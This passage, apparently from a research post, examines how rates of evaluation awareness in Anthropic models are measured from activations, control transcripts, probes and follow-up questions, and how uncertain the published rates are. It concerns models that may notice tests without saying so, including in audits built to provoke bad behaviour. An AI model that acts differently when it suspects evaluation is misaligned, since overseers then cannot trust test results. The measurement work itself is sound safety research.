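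Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They call the 50-token rule arbitrary and write that a measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being evaluated 20% of the time. They recommend reading the measure as "a relative metric for comparing across evaluations or conditions". The post reports that the autoencoder indicates awareness on 26% of problems, which readers could easily take as an absolute rate.

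Comparisons still need similar error rates on both sides. Steering the model or rewriting prompts within one evaluation keeps more things constant than comparing SWE-bench with a blackmail scenario, where differences in response length alone could change the procedure's sensitivity. The difference between SWE-bench and the Claude Code controls is at least unlikely to be due to chance, since 26% and 4% would be more than three standard errors apart even with only 50 transcripts in each group.

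### Rates in later system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a rate for a different unit. The rate comes from automated audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic first removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation, then read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before each reply. This position is close to the fixed point in the auditor's definition.

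Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 7.6% showed some form of awareness, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The rate could therefore be anywhere from 7.6% to 17.0%, depending on how the ambiguous turns are classified, even before accounting for any errors in the readout. Counting by conversation or investigation instead of by turn changes the rate at least as much. Unverbalized awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversation branches (each a separate conversation to the tested model), and most complete investigations contained some latent awareness.

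The control was much larger than the one for Opus 4.6. In 465 Claude Code transcripts with about 2,700 turns, the readout flagged awareness in seven turns, or 0.26%. At that false positive rate, almost none of the 7.6% would be false positives. But Anthropic cautions that false positives might be more common in higher-stakes real deployments, which most of its Claude Code sessions don't resemble.

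*Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the card, divides the 7.6% into three groups:

- 6.5% of turns in which only the readout found awareness
- 0.8% in which only the model's writing showed it
- 0.3% in which both did

The readout flagged awareness in 6.8% of turns in total. The lower bound on the true rate is 6.6% with a false positive rate of 0.26%, but it would be 1.9% if the false positive rate on high-stakes conversations were 5%.

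The same figures give a rough estimate of sensitivity. The model stated its suspicion in 1.1% of turns, and the readout flagged about 27% of these (0.3/1.1). If it also flagged 27% of unstated suspicions, and nearly all of its flags were correct, capture–recapture would put the true rate at about 25% (6.8%/0.27). Even if both assumptions hold, the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 30% because the published percentages are rounded.

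The 25% estimate could be too low or too high. The readout and the model's statements probably both catch blatant tests more often than subtle ones, which would make the estimate too low. But the model may sometimes become suspicious only after it starts to reply. The readout at the colon couldn't have caught those suspicions, so counting them as misses would make the estimate too high. Still, the calculation shows that the published 7.6% constrains the true rate very little.

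In June 2026, Anthropic dropped the any-token rule when it measured evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5. It sampled 300 tokens per transcript and used the percentage whose descriptions indicated awareness. Sampling more tokens doesn't by itself raise this percentage. Anthropic then reported how well the percentage distinguished audit transcripts from real Claude Code sessions. This comparison doesn't estimate how often the model is aware of being evaluated.

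Anthropic also applied two other measures to the same audits: a composite of three contrastive probes, read on the same 300 tokens, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation. All three measures distinguished audits from deployment and rose with how suspicious another model rated the scenario. Their correlations across individual transcripts were positive but small. The probes scored audits built from real coding sessions about the same as the sessions themselves, while the autoencoder and the follow-up question indicated markedly more awareness in the audits.

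Good measures can have small correlations when the concept is rare. Two yes-or-no probes as accurate as the auditor's, with independent errors, would have a correlation of only 0.29 at a true rate of 4%, compared with 0.58 at a true rate of 50%. These figures are only a rough guide to Anthropic's measures, which are continuous. But Anthropic found high rates of awareness with all three methods, which makes small correlations harder to explain by rarity.

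Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that some or all of them may be noisy or flawed. A latent class model has no single rate to estimate if the measures capture different things, and its estimate will be imprecise if they are noisy, because J is then small. Choosing more similar measures to avoid the first problem would make shared errors more likely.

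The errors may also change between versions of the autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training. But Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increase as standard training continues, and proposed a different training signal that curbs the increase. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can make an autoencoder worse at some auditing tasks, and developed extensions that reduce false claims. An auditor who switches to a newer autoencoder therefore has to rerun the controls and can't compare the new rates directly with the old ones.
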